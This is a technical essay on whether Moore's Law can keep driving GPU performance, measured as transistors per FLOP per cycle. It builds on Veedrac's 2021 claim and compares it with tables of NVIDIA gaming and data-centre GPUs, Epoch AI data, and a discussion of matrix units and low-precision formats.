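# Transistors per unit of GPU compute, and whether Moore's Law can keep driving GPU performance

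## The claim and the quantities behind it

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many arithmetic operations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes, but they now also use them to run scientific simulations and train AI models. Like every modern processor, a GPU consists mainly of transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, and the largest GPUs have more than a hundred billion of them. For about sixty years, manufacturers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals, a trend known as Moore's Law. How much faster these added transistors make GPUs depends on how many transistors a given amount of arithmetic takes, and on whether that number changes as chips grow.

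In December 2021, a forum writer called Veedrac compared the peak arithmetic speed of GPUs with their transistor counts, in a long essay on how much computing hardware could still improve. Most GPUs came out at 500 to 1,000 operations per second for each transistor. "Very roughly", he wrote, this implies one or two million transistors for each 32-bit operation a GPU completes per clock cycle. He saw no trend in either direction among high-end cards. Cheap cards did seem to be improving, but he gave that little weight because manufacturers often sell them with large parts of the chip unused. He inferred from the flat trend that "in the long run" Moore's Law, "to the extent that it continues", will suffice to drive downstream performance, meaning the speed of the work users want done.

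Veedrac had no chart that he thought good enough to publish, so he judged "no trend" by eye. His inference is about how much performance more transistors would provide, and it leaves open whether transistor counts will keep rising. He did expect them to, and Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites him for the view that density could probably still rise 20- to 100-fold. He later graded his own forecasts in *the pace of progress 4 years later*. Someone could reject the density forecast and still accept the ratio.

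He was writing against a common view that chip scaling had stalled or was about to. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the GPU maker NVIDIA, had told reporters in 2019 that Moore's Law "has finished". The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, expected the dimensions of logic circuits to stop shrinking after 2028. If both were right, and if buying ever more chips was too expensive, AI could not advance much further by using more computation. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* later raised a similar concern, that the computation going into language models might run into fundamental limits by the end of the decade. Huang repeated his view in Berlin in October 2026, saying that Moore's Law had basically reached its end and that improvement therefore had to come from whole systems, software and algorithms, according to *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设*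 (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. NVIDIA sells designs and systems, so it has an interest in this claim, but the claim may still be true.

### From a transistor to a FLOP

A typical transistor is a channel of silicon with an electrical contact at each end and a metal electrode, the gate, on top of a thin insulating layer. The gate controls whether current flows through the channel, as the physicist Richard Jones explains in Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*. A transistor is therefore a switch that other transistors can operate. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, such as one that outputs "on" only when both its inputs are on. Thousands make a circuit that multiplies two binary numbers. Others store data or move it around the chip.

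Signals take time to settle, so the chip works in steps timed by a clock. At each tick, the circuits take in new inputs and pass on their finished results. The time from one tick to the next is a clock cycle, and a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz (GHz) goes through 1.5 billion cycles per second.

The arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. In the FP32 format, each number takes up 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. One operation on such numbers is a FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The main operation is the multiply-add, a × b + c, because rotating a shape or multiplying two matrices takes many multiply-adds. A GPU's basic arithmetic unit, the FP32 core (NVIDIA calls it a "CUDA core"), does one multiply-add per cycle, which by convention counts as two FLOP. A GPU with 5,000 cores therefore completes 10,000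 FLOP per cycle.

Veedrac's ratio divides all the transistors on the chip by the number of FLOPs it can perform per cycle. At two million transistors per FLOP per cycle, each core accounts for four million, far more than a multiply-add circuit needs. The rest are in on-chip memory, the logic that schedules work, the links to outside memory, and hardware for other jobs such as video. Changing the number of transistors in any of these parts changes the ratio, even if the arithmetic circuits stay the same.

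### Why more transistors help a GPU more than a CPU

A central processing unit (CPU) is designed to run one sequence of instructions as fast as possible. In much ordinary code, each step needs the result of the step before, so a second multiplier doesn't help while the program is waiting for the first to finish. CPU designers have used transistors to reduce this waiting. Glaskowsky's *NVIDIA Fermi* lists several techniques, including pipelining (starting an instruction before the last one has finished), speculative execution (working ahead on a guess) and caching (keeping data that will probably be needed close by). These techniques increase speed, but by a smaller proportion than they increase the number of transistors.

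Graphics is different because a high-definition picture has about two million pixels, and the chip can work out the colour of most of them without knowing the colour of their neighbours. According to the *Introduction* to NVIDIA's programming guide, a CPU runs a few tens of instruction sequences, or threads, in parallel, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly. The GPU therefore uses more of its transistors for processing data and fewer for caching and flow control.

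A lecture slide by Fatahalian (2011) compares a four-core Intel CPU with an AMD GPU, the Radeon HD 5870. The CPU reached about 100 billion FLOP/s with 730 million transistors, and the GPU reached about 2.7 trillion FLOP/s with 2.2 billion transistors. The GPU therefore had three times as many transistors but 27 times the peak arithmetic, or about nine times as much per transistor.

Veedrac's argument, though, depends less on the GPU's head start than on how GPUs scale. Early GPUs had separate hardware for each stage of drawing a picture. In the GeForce 8 series, NVIDIA merged three kinds of processing into one array of identical processors. The textbook appendix *Graphics and Computing GPUs* explains that a designer can then add cores to get more total throughput, or use the same design with fewer cores for a cheap card. According to an article in ACM Queue, programs written for NVIDIA's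 CUDA system scale to hundreds of cores and thousands of threads without the programmer having to manage the scaling. So twice the transistors can mean twice the cores and twice the work per cycle, as long as the task splits into enough independent pieces and the rest of the chip can keep the added cores supplied with data.

### Three things called Moore's Law

The other half of the argument is the supply of transistors. The term "Moore's Law" is ambiguous here, because people use it for the density of transistors on the silicon, the number in a whole device, and the cost of each one.

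All of these quantities already appear in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Moore asked how many components a circuit should hold to minimize the cost of each one. With too few, the cost of the chip and package is spread over very little circuitry; with too many, defects ruin too large a share of the chips. The cheapest number was then about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year, which would take it to 65,000 by 1975. That projection concerns the component count, but Moore also addressed cost and density. He expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, and he calculated that a square inch of silicon had room for a quarter of a million components, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch.

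The number of components on a chip is their density times the chip's area. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) used this to break down the growth in that number since 1959, which was about 65,000-fold for the most complex chips. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly wasting less space between components. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling to slow from every year to every two years by the end of the decade, the pace most people now quote.

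Cost per transistor is the cost of a given area of finished silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. For a long time, manufacturers kept the cost per unit area nearly constant, so every gain in density also cut the cost per transistor. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* reports that each generation shrank lengths by 30%, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and that the cost per transistor fell by 20–30% a year. During that period, it hardly mattered which meaning of Moore's Law a speaker had in mind.

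In 2015 the lithography specialist Chris Mack wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that the cost per area had been rising by about 10% a year while the area per transistor shrank by about 25%. At those rates transistors were still getting 17 or 18% cheaper each year, but Mack warned that the trend could soon reverse. Hutcheson, an analyst who had championed the law for forty years, says in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) that it has reversed, because the cost of a given area of wafer now rises faster than density does. Or-Bach, who runs a company named for 3D chips and had declared the end of cost scaling in 2014, cites Google's Milind Shah as saying that the cost per transistor stopped falling much earlier, at the 28 nm generation, and has been flat since.

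It is less clear that Moore's Law has weakened in its other two senses, density and transistor count. Veedrac plotted density on the leading manufacturing process and found that it had doubled every 2.5 years for half a century. Jones looked at the smallest area a transistor can occupy and found that density growth has slowed markedly since 2020. For count, Koomey (2026) uses CPU data up to 2025 in *What's next for computing?* and concludes that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing". CPUs may be a poor guide to GPUs, though. Mack observed in IEEE Spectrum that most chips had stopped using as many transistors as manufacturing allowed, and named the highest-end GPUs as one of the few exceptions.

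A GPU's transistor count sets its peak speed. Veedrac used transistor density as a stand-in for the count, reasoning that chip size is a commercial choice rather than a technical limit. But a manufacturer can double the count without raising density by putting two pieces of silicon in one package. If the cost per transistor has stopped falling, the silicon for that GPU costs about twice as much. Moore's Law could then be enough to keep making each GPU faster, but buyers would get no more speed per dollar.

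### The identity

One line of arithmetic connects these quantities:

peak FLOP/s = transistors × clock frequency ÷ (transistors per FLOP per cycle)

Dividing the transistor count by the ratio gives the FLOP completed in each cycle, and multiplying that by the clock speed gives the FLOP completed each second. This is true by definition, because the ratio is the transistor count divided by the FLOP per cycle. It predicts performance only when combined with a claim about how the ratio changes as the transistor count rises, and Veedrac made such a claim.

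A GPU with 20 billion transistors, a ratio of 2 million transistors per FLOP per cycle, and a 1.5 GHz clock completes 10,000 FLOP per cycle, or 15 trillion per second (15 TFLOP/s). If the number of transistors doubles while the ratio and clock stay the same, performance doubles to 30 TFLOP/s.

| Transistors | Transistors per FLOP per cycle | FLOP per cycle | Peak TFLOP/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
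| 20 billion | 2.0 million | 10,000 | 15 | – |
| 40 billion | 2.0 million (flat) | 20,000 | 30 | 2.0× |
| 40 billion | 1.6 million (down a fifth) | 25,000 | 37.5 | 2.5× |
| 40 billion | 2.4 million (up a fifth) | 16,667 | 25 | 1.67× |

If the number of transistors per unit of compute stays constant, peak performance doubles when the transistor count doubles. The argument therefore requires only that this ratio not rise. A falling ratio would add to the gains from Moore's Law, while a rising one would reduce them. The reduction would be fairly mild in any single generation, because the ratio would have to double along with the count to cancel the gain entirely.

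Changes in the number of transistors per unit of compute compound over many generations. Five doublings multiply the transistor count by 32. If the ratio of transistors to compute stays flat, peak performance also rises 32-fold. If the ratio falls by a fifth at every doubling, performance rises about 98-fold, and if it rises by a fifth, about 13-fold. A drift that is hard to see between one product and the next can largely determine the gain over a decade or so, so trends judged by eye need caution.

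Veedrac's raw measure was FLOP/s per transistor, which equals the clock frequency divided by the number of transistors per FLOP per cycle. His conversion of 500–1,000 FLOP/s per transistor to one or two million transistors per FLOP per cycle is exact only at 1 GHz. At 1.5 GHz, the same measurements give 1.5 to 3 million. (The GPU in the example, at 750 FLOP/s per transistor, is in the middle of his range.) One measure can also stay flat while the other changes. If clocks rose by half over some period while FLOP/s per transistor stayed constant, the number of transistors per FLOP per cycle must also have risen by half. Performance would still have tracked transistor count, but extrapolating that trend would assume that clocks keep rising.

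Peak FLOP/s is also a ceiling. A GPU's delivered performance is its peak times the fraction of that peak it can use, and heat and slow memory are the main limits on that fraction. If the chip gives off more heat than its cooling can remove, it has to slow its clock or leave some circuits idle. If memory sends data too slowly, the cores have to wait. Suppose the 15 TFLOP/s GPU uses half its peak, delivering 7.5 TFLOP/s. A successor with twice the transistors and a flat ratio has a peak of 30 TFLOP/s, but if it can use only 40% of that, it delivers 12 TFLOP/s, or 1.6 times as much. Veedrac can therefore infer downstream performance from the ratio only if the usable fraction also stays steady.

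Veedrac knew that the fraction of peak FP32 performance that games can use may change sharply between generations. By his figures, NVIDIA's RTX 3080 had 296% of the peak FP32 rate of its predecessor, the RTX 2080, but ran games at only about 165% of the speed. NVIDIA had taken a part of the chip that previously handled only whole numbers and let it do FP32 work as well, which doubled the peak rate of each processing block but sped up games by much less. The fraction of the peak that games could use fell by more than two-fifths in one generation. Veedrac expected differences of this size to even out over time, and his qualifier "in the long run" depends largely on that.

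## Measuring transistors per FLOP on real GPUs

Veedrac's one to two million transistors per FLOP per cycle assumes a 1 GHz clock, and high-end cards were already well past that speed when he wrote. NVIDIA rated the RTX 3090, its top gaming card of 2020, at 1.7 GHz, and it rates the RTX 5090 of 2025 at 2.4 GHz. At those clocks, his measurements give much larger numbers:

| Clock | Transistors per FLOP per cycle, at 1,000 FLOP/s per transistor | The same, at 500 FLOP/s per transistor |
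|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GHz | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 1.7 GHz | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |
| 2.4 GHz | 2.4 million | 4.8 million |

Rising clock speeds can hide an increase in the number of transistors per FLOP. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 (2022) delivers only 15% more FLOP/s per transistor than the GTX 1080 Ti (2017), even though its clock is 59% faster. The number of transistors behind each FLOP per cycle rose by 39%, from 1.67 million to 2.33 million, which offset most of the gain from the faster clock.

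The 4090 has 6.4 times as many transistors as the 1080 Ti but completes only 4.6 times as many operations per cycle. Its peak speed is 7.3 times as high because its clock is also faster. NVIDIA then rated the 5090 at a slightly lower clock than the 4090, so later cards may not get a similar gain from clock speed.

### Gaming cards

The calculation needs a transistor count, a core count and a clock speed. Counting two FLOP per core per cycle works for both old and new cards because NVIDIA's cores have combined a multiplication and an addition since 2006, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains. Early cores rounded twice and later ones round once, but the combined step counts as two operations either way.

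The figures for the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 come from NVIDIA's architecture document for the RTX 50 series, and those for the RTX 2080 Ti come from its document for the RTX 40 series. The figures for the three oldest cards come from NVIDIA's launch specifications. Clock speeds are boost clocks, which a card can reach when heat and power allow. The exception is the GTX 580, whose arithmetic cores ran at a fixed clock.

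| Gaming card | Year | Transistors (billions) | FP32 cores | Clock (GHz) | Peak TFLOP/s | FLOP/s per transistor | Transistors per FLOP per cycle (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 3.0 | 512 | 1.54 | 1.6 | 527 | 2.93 |
| GTX 680 | 2012 | 3.5 | 1,536 | 1.06 | 3.3 | 918 | 1.15 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | 12.0 | 3,584 | 1.58 | 11.3 | 945 | 1.67 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 18.6 | 4,352 | 1.64 | 14.2 | 765 | 2.14 |
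| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 28.3 | 10,496 | 1.70 | 35.6 | 1,257 | 1.35 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 76.3 | 16,384 | 2.52 | 82.6 | 1,082 | 2.33 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 92.2 | 21,760 | 2.41 | 104.8 | 1,136 | 2.12 |

The ratio fell by more than half between the first two cards, climbed for six years, dropped by over a third and then jumped again. A line fitted to the logarithm of the ratio for all seven cards gives growth of 0.3% a year, which is almost flat. Without the GTX 580, the same fit gives nearly 5% a year, enough to double the ratio in about fifteen years. Seven cards are too few to tell whether the ratio is flat or rising.

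The 61% fall in transistors per FLOP per cycle from the GTX 580 to the GTX 680 also overstates the improvement. NVIDIA ran the 580's arithmetic cores at twice the speed of the surrounding circuitry. It stopped doing this on the 680 and fitted three times as many cores, running at about two-thirds of the speed of the 580's. As a result, FLOP/s per transistor rose by only 74%, when it would have risen by about 150% at a constant clock speed.

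FLOP/s per transistor has a clearer trend, roughly doubling over the fifteen years, and the last three cards are all above Veedrac's range of 500 to 1,000. On this measure, top gaming cards have done somewhat better than his "neutral" trend.

The comparison can start a little earlier, with NVIDIA's G92 chip from October 2007. TechSpot's *25 Years Later* lists it at 754 million transistors, and Peddie's *The Evolution of Shaders* (2025) lists 128 cores for high-end cards of that year. This works out to 2.9 million transistors per FLOP per cycle, about the same as the GTX 580 and more than any later card in the table.

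High-end graphics cards went from 128 cores in 2007 to 21,760 in 2025, according to Peddie, an analyst who has followed graphics chips for decades. He writes that this growth "far exceeds Moore's Law", but a 170-fold increase over 18 years is a doubling every 2.4 years, slower than the law's usual two-year doubling. Core counts did grow faster than transistor counts on the same chips, which rose about 122-fold. Transistors per core therefore fell by a little over a quarter in 18 years, a smaller change than has sometimes occurred in a single generation.

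TechSpot reached an apparently similar result, finding that both NVIDIA and AMD had raised "processing performance per unit die density" over 14 years. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measure equals FLOP/s per transistor multiplied by the chip's area. A chip twice as large scores twice as high even if it uses its transistors no better, and the NVIDIA chip that TechSpot compares with the G92 is 2.3 times its size.

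### Data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are a separate line of large chips for scientific computing and AI. For the P100 and V100, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* gives the transistor counts, and Wccftech gives the core counts and clock speeds. NVIDIA reports 54.2 billion transistors for the A100 and 208 billion for the B200, split across two pieces of silicon. Rubin is the generation NVIDIA introduced in 2026. The clock speeds for the last three GPUs are inferred from NVIDIA's peak ratings, which are approximate for the B200 and Rubin.

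| Data-centre GPU | Year | Transistors (billions) | FP32 cores | Clock (GHz) | Peak TFLOP/s | FLOP/s per transistor | Transistors per FLOP per cycle (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 3,584 | 1.48 | 10.6 | 693 | 2.13 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 5,120 | 1.53 | 15.7 | 742 | 2.06 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 6,912 | 1.41 | 19.5 | 360 | 3.92 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 16,896 | 1.98 | 67 | 838 | 2.37 |
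| B200 | 2024 | 208 | 18,944 | 2.0 | 75 | 360 | 5.5 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | 28,672 | 2.3 | 130 | 390 | 5.9 |

From the P100 to Rubin, the number of transistors grew 22-fold while FP32 operations per cycle grew only eightfold. Transistors per FP32 operation per cycle therefore rose 25% with each doubling of the transistor count. FLOP/s per transistor fell by nearly half, even though clock speeds increased.

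The rise is very uneven. The ratio barely changed from the P100 to the V100, nearly doubled with the A100, and then fell most of the way back with the H100, ending close to where it had been six years earlier. GPU makers group cores into repeated blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The H100 has 128 FP32 cores per block, up from 64 in the A100, so NVIDIA (2022) described each block as twice as fast at the same clock. With 64 cores per block, the H100 would have had 4.7 million transistors per FLOP per cycle.

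The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 but only 12% more FP32 cores. NVIDIA designed it mainly to multiply matrices in shorter number formats, which the FP32 count doesn't include. The FP32 ratio is therefore a poor measure of what a recent data-centre GPU can do for AI. It does show that FP32 throughput no longer grows in proportion to transistor count, which matters to anyone whose software depends on ordinary FP32 arithmetic.

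### Epoch AI's dataset

Epoch AI's dataset of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 is better evidence of a trend than a few famous products. Epoch AI counted FP32 arithmetic without matrix units and reported each GPU's transistors per core. Halving these numbers gives transistors per FLOP.

GPUs in the full dataset have 600,000 to 40 million transistors per core, or 0.3 to 20 million per FLOP per cycle. Those used in leading machine-learning experiments have about 2.6 to 12 million per core, or 1.3 to 6 million per FLOP per cycle. (Epoch's main text gives this group's minimum as 2.4 million per core, or 1.2 million per FLOP per cycle.) Veedrac's one to two million per FLOP per cycle overlaps the bottom of the machine-learning range. The B200 and Rubin, both released after Epoch's data end, would be near the top, with 11 to 12 million transistors per core.

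The number of transistors per FLOP varies 67-fold across GPUs, so no single figure applies to all of them. But Epoch found that, on average, core counts and transistor counts grew at nearly the same rate, with core counts doubling every 2.70 years and transistor counts every 2.68 years. At those rates, the number of transistors per core would rise by only 3% over fifteen years.

Epoch gave the doubling times to argue that the growth in cores already accounts for chips getting larger, not to test Veedrac's claim. They are good evidence for a flat ratio, though less exact than two nearly equal numbers suggest. The standard error on the core trend alone allows anything from a fall of about a sixth to a rise of about a quarter in the ratio over the fifteen years. The real uncertainty is larger, because several cards often share one chip and so are not independent observations. Even so, the data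 seem to rule out the kind of drift that would matter most. If the ratio had risen by a fifth each time the transistor count doubled, it would have nearly tripled over the period.

Epoch's fitted trends imply that clock speeds rose by a factor of roughly 1.7 between 2006 and 2021. Cores increased about 47-fold over that period and peak FLOP/s about 81-fold, and any growth in peak speed beyond the growth in cores has to come from the clock. With a flat number of transistors per core, FLOP/s per transistor must have risen by about the same factor.

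This doesn't quite match the flat FLOP/s per transistor that Veedrac saw. In Epoch's data, that figure rises and the ratio stays flat, which is better news for GPU performance. The choice of cards may explain some of the disagreement, since Veedrac looked for a trend among high-end cards and Epoch fitted all cards. However, the seven gaming cards above are all high-end, and they look more like Epoch's result. An average over all GPUs could still hide a rise in the ratio in one part of the market, and the six data-centre GPUs suggest that this has since happened.

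### Cores that buyers can't use

A manufacturer's transistor count covers the whole chip, including any parts that are switched off. Large chips often have a defect, and manufacturers turn off the affected block so they can sell the rest. They also turn off working cores to make a cheaper product from the same silicon. Both practices raise the measured number of transistors per FLOP, because the count includes the disabled cores' transistors even though those cores no longer do any computation.

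The H100 is sold with 16,896 of its 18,432 cores enabled, which raises its transistors per FLOP by 9%. TechPowerUp, a graphics hardware database, lists 8,192 cores for the full A100 chip, of which 6,912 are enabled in the product.

| GPU | Cores on the chip | Cores on the product | Ratio for the full chip (millions) | Ratio as sold (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8,192 | 6,912 | 3.31 | 3.92 |
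| H100 | 18,432 | 16,896 | 2.17 | 2.37 |
| RTX 3090 | 10,752 | 10,496 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| RTX 4090 | 18,432 | 16,384 | 2.07 | 2.33 |
| RTX 5090 | 24,576 | 21,760 | 1.88 | 2.12 |

The share of disabled cores changes from one generation to the next, so it can create a false trend. The ratio rose by 73% between the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 as sold, but by 57% between the full chips. Most of that rise is real, and the rest is because NVIDIA enabled nearly all the cores on the RTX 3090 but a smaller share on the RTX 4090.

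The ratio can be more misleading for cheaper cards. The RTX 3070 has 17.4 billion transistors and the RTX 4070 has 35.8 billion, but both have 5,888 working cores, so the ratio appears to have doubled in one generation, from 1.5 to 3.0 million. However, NVIDIA also sells the 4070's chip as the RTX 4070 Ti, with 7,680 working cores, which gives a ratio of 2.3 million. This is a good reason to give the trend in low-end cards little weight, as Veedrac did.

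### Which clock to use

The main advantage of measuring transistors per FLOP per cycle is that the result doesn't depend on clock speed, as FLOP/s per transistor does. Manufacturers normally quote peak FLOP/s at the boost clock, but a chip may run more slowly under heavy load. Tom's Hardware noted that the A100's published performance figures all assume 1.41 GHz, which the chip "may or may not maintain under heavy workloads".

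Cards also have a base clock, which is lower than the boost clock. Custom PC's *Nvidia Ada Lovelace GPU architecture explained* gives base clocks of 1.395 GHz for the RTX 3090 and 2.235 GHz for the RTX 4090. The 3090 delivers 16% more FLOP/s per transistor than the 4090 at boost clocks, but only 8% more at base clocks. The rated boost clock can also understate a card's speed. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* cites a measured maximum of 2.91 GHz for the RTX 5090, a fifth above its rated boost clock. At that speed, the card would reach 1,370 FLOP/s per transistor instead of 1,136.

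Even the official figure for a single product can change. When NVIDIA announced the H100 in 2022, it gave a preliminary FP32 peak of 60 TFLOP/s, which a summary called *H100 white paper* pairs with a boost clock of 1.78 GHz. NVIDIA's final specification is 67 TFLOP/s. This revision raised the chip's FLOP/s per transistor from 750 to 838, with no change in the number of cores or transistors.

### Transistors with other jobs

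Neither measure distinguishes a transistor in an arithmetic unit from one that stores data or helps draw reflections. In the RTX 40 series, NVIDIA enlarged the level-2 cache, a pool of fast memory that the whole chip shares. It grew from 6 megabytes on the full chip used in the RTX 3090 to 96 megabytes on the full chip used in the RTX 4090, which might explain why the ratio jumped between the two cards.

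By a rough calculation, the larger cache accounts for only a small part of the increase. The cache is made of SRAM, a type of memory that normally uses six transistors per bit, so the extra 90 megabytes take about 4.5 billion transistors, plus some for control circuits. The 4090 has 48 billion more transistors than the 3090 in total. Without the added cache, its ratio would have been about 2.2 million instead of 2.33 million, still far above the 3090's 1.35 million.

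NVIDIA has not published a breakdown of the remainder, but its architecture document describes several additions that do no ordinary FP32 arithmetic, including matrix units that accept 8-bit numbers, new ray-tracing hardware, and a unit that estimates motion between video frames. NVIDIA also wrote that it used "high speed transistors in critical paths" to reach the higher clock speed. Designing for a faster clock often takes more circuitry, so this may account for some of the rise in transistors per FLOP per cycle.

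Graphics hardware can't be the whole explanation for high ratios either. NVIDIA built the H100 mainly for computing, and only two of its 66 pairs of processing blocks can run every stage of rendering an image. Yet its ratio of 2.37 million is almost the same as the 4090's. The H100 uses transistors for other things that the FP32 count doesn't include. For example, it does 64-bit arithmetic at half its FP32 rate, while the 4090 does it at one sixty-fourth.

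### What counts as an FP32 core

The RTX 3000 series is the most ambiguous case, because its FP32 rate per block doubled but games sped up by much less than double. Each block in the RTX 2080 Ti has 64 cores for FP32 and separate units for whole-number arithmetic, which programs use for tasks such as working out where data is in memory. Each block in the RTX 3090 has 64 cores that do only FP32 and another 64 that can do either FP32 or whole-number arithmetic, but not both in the same cycle.

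By NVIDIA's count of 128 cores per block, transistors per FLOP per cycle fell by 37% between the two cards, from 2.14 million to 1.35 million. If only the cores that always do FP32 are counted, the ratio rose by 26%, to 2.70 million. Whether the ratio fell or rose therefore depends on how often programs need the shared cores for work other than FP32.

If a game needs one whole-number operation for every three floating-point ones, a block in the 3090 uses 32 of its 128 slots per cycle for whole numbers, leaving 96 for FP32. A block in the 2080 Ti still does its full 64 FP32 operations because separate units handle the whole numbers. The gain per block is therefore 50% instead of the advertised 100%, and the 3090's effective ratio is 1.8 million. NVIDIA's own claims also suggest a smaller gain in practice. It advertised twice the FP32 speed at the same clock, but said that conventional graphics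 ran up to 1.7 times faster, which is a best case and compares whole GPUs.

In the RTX 5090, NVIDIA made all 128 cores per block able to do either FP32 or integer arithmetic. This doubled the peak integer rate relative to the 4090's design at the same clock, but left the FP32 rate per block unchanged. Any extra transistors this required therefore raise the number of transistors per FP32 FLOP.

A GPU can even become more useful while its transistors-per-FLOP ratio gets worse. TechSpot compared two AMD chips made with the same manufacturing process. Vega 20 packed in as much FP32 arithmetic as possible, but programmers found it hard to use all of it at once. AMD chose a more flexible layout for its successor, Navi 10, and accepted lower FP32 throughput.

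## Matrix units and lower precision

The B200 barely improves on the H100 in FP32, but it is 2.3 times as fast at multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of matrix multiplication, and developers now do nearly all of it in 16 bits or fewer.

FP32 ratings stopped being a useful guide to AI performance in 2017, when NVIDIA introduced the V100, its first GPU with matrix units (circuits that multiply small matrices directly, which NVIDIA calls "Tensor Cores"). Epoch AI lists the V100's peak speed as about 16 TFLOP/s in FP32. With 16-bit numbers, it lists 31 TFLOP/s on the ordinary cores and 120 TFLOP/s on the matrix units. Using shorter numbers therefore roughly doubled the peak speed, and using the matrix units as well roughly quadrupled the 16-bit speed.

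Mixed-precision training let AI developers move to 16 bits. The GPU multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32 bits, so that rounding errors don't build up in long sums. Patel and Chen (2025) write in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* that this made it possible to train models at lower precision without losing accuracy.

### Inside a matrix unit

A matrix unit computes D = A × B + C, where each letter is a small matrix (4×4 in the V100). Each of the 16 numbers in D is the sum of four products and one number from C, which takes four multiply-adds, so D takes 64. The unit does all 64 (128 FLOP) in one clock cycle, while an FP32 core does one multiply-add. A V100 processing block has eight matrix units, which together complete 1,024 FLOP per cycle, compared with 128 for its 64 FP32 cores.

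To use the unit, a program copies pieces of the matrices from on-chip memory into registers, the small memories beside the arithmetic circuits. It then issues a matrix instruction, and the unit reads the registers, does the arithmetic and writes the result back.

Much of the benefit comes from needing fewer instructions. By Patel and Chen's figures, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules of energy to issue an instruction and 1.5 picojoules to do a simple 16-bit multiply-add. If every multiply-add needs its own instruction, about 95% of the energy is overhead. Sharing one instruction among 64 multiply-adds cuts the overhead to about 0.5 picojoules each. It also lets the transistors that fetch and schedule instructions support far more arithmetic.

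The matrix unit also reduces data movement. Doing 64 multiply-adds separately means fetching 128 numbers to multiply, but A and B contain only 32 numbers in total, and the unit uses each one four times. For n×n matrices, it does n³ multiply-adds on 2n² numbers, so larger units use each number more times.

This is why NVIDIA has mostly made its matrix units larger instead of adding more of them. The A100 has four per block instead of eight, but each does four times as much work. Rubin also has four per block, and each can do about 1,000 multiply-adds per cycle at 16-bit precision, 16 times as many as the first version.

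But the additional savings from larger units shrink quickly. On the energy figures above, sharing an instruction among 64 multiply-adds cuts the energy for each from 31.5 to about 2 picojoules. Sharing it among 1,024 cuts this only to about 1.5, because nearly all the remaining energy goes to the arithmetic. These figures leave out data movement, where larger units still help, but they suggest that most of the gain came with the first matrix units.

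Larger units also have drawbacks. A small matrix may leave part of the unit idle. The units also need more on-chip memory to supply them with data. For the B200's generation, NVIDIA added 256 kilobytes of special memory to each block. At six transistors per bit, that is about 1.9 billion transistors on a B200, or just under 1% of the total.

### Why shorter numbers need less circuitry

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits. To multiply two of them, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the digits. Much as in long multiplication on paper, it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results. Two numbers with n significant bits give n × n one-bit products, so halving n cuts the number of products to a quarter and reduces the number of adders needed to sum them by about as much.

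| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 576 |
| TF32 | 19 | 11 | 121 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (more precise version) | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The significant bits include an implicit leading 1 that the format doesn't store. An FP32 multiplier forms almost five times as many one-bit products as an FP16 multiplier, and 144 times as many as an FP4 one. BF16 takes up as much memory as FP16 but needs a smaller multiplier, because it uses more of its bits for the exponent, leaving fewer significant bits.

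The rest of a matrix unit shrinks less. The wires and registers that deliver the numbers shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. The circuits that keep the running total don't shrink at all if the total stays at 32 bits. NVIDIA made these circuits smaller in the H100, which in practice keeps a 22-bit total when it multiplies 8-bit numbers. According to Patel and Chen, programs then have to pass partial totals to the ordinary cores at intervals to keep training accurate.

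Halving the number of bits usually doubles a GPU's peak speed, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, even though the multipliers shrink by much more than half.

### The ratio in 16, 8 and 4 bits

Transistors per FLOP per cycle can be calculated for matrix units in the same way as for FP32 cores. In 16-bit formats, each block completes 1,024 FLOP per cycle on the V100 and 2,048 on the A100. Patel and Chen report that the rate doubled with every generation, which gives 4,096 for the H100 and 8,192 for the B200. These rates are more reliable than those found by dividing peak speed by the rated clock, because the H100 runs its matrix units at a different clock from its FP32 cores. Its peak of 990 TFLOP/s implies about 1.83 GHz for the matrix units, compared with 1.98 GHz for the cores.

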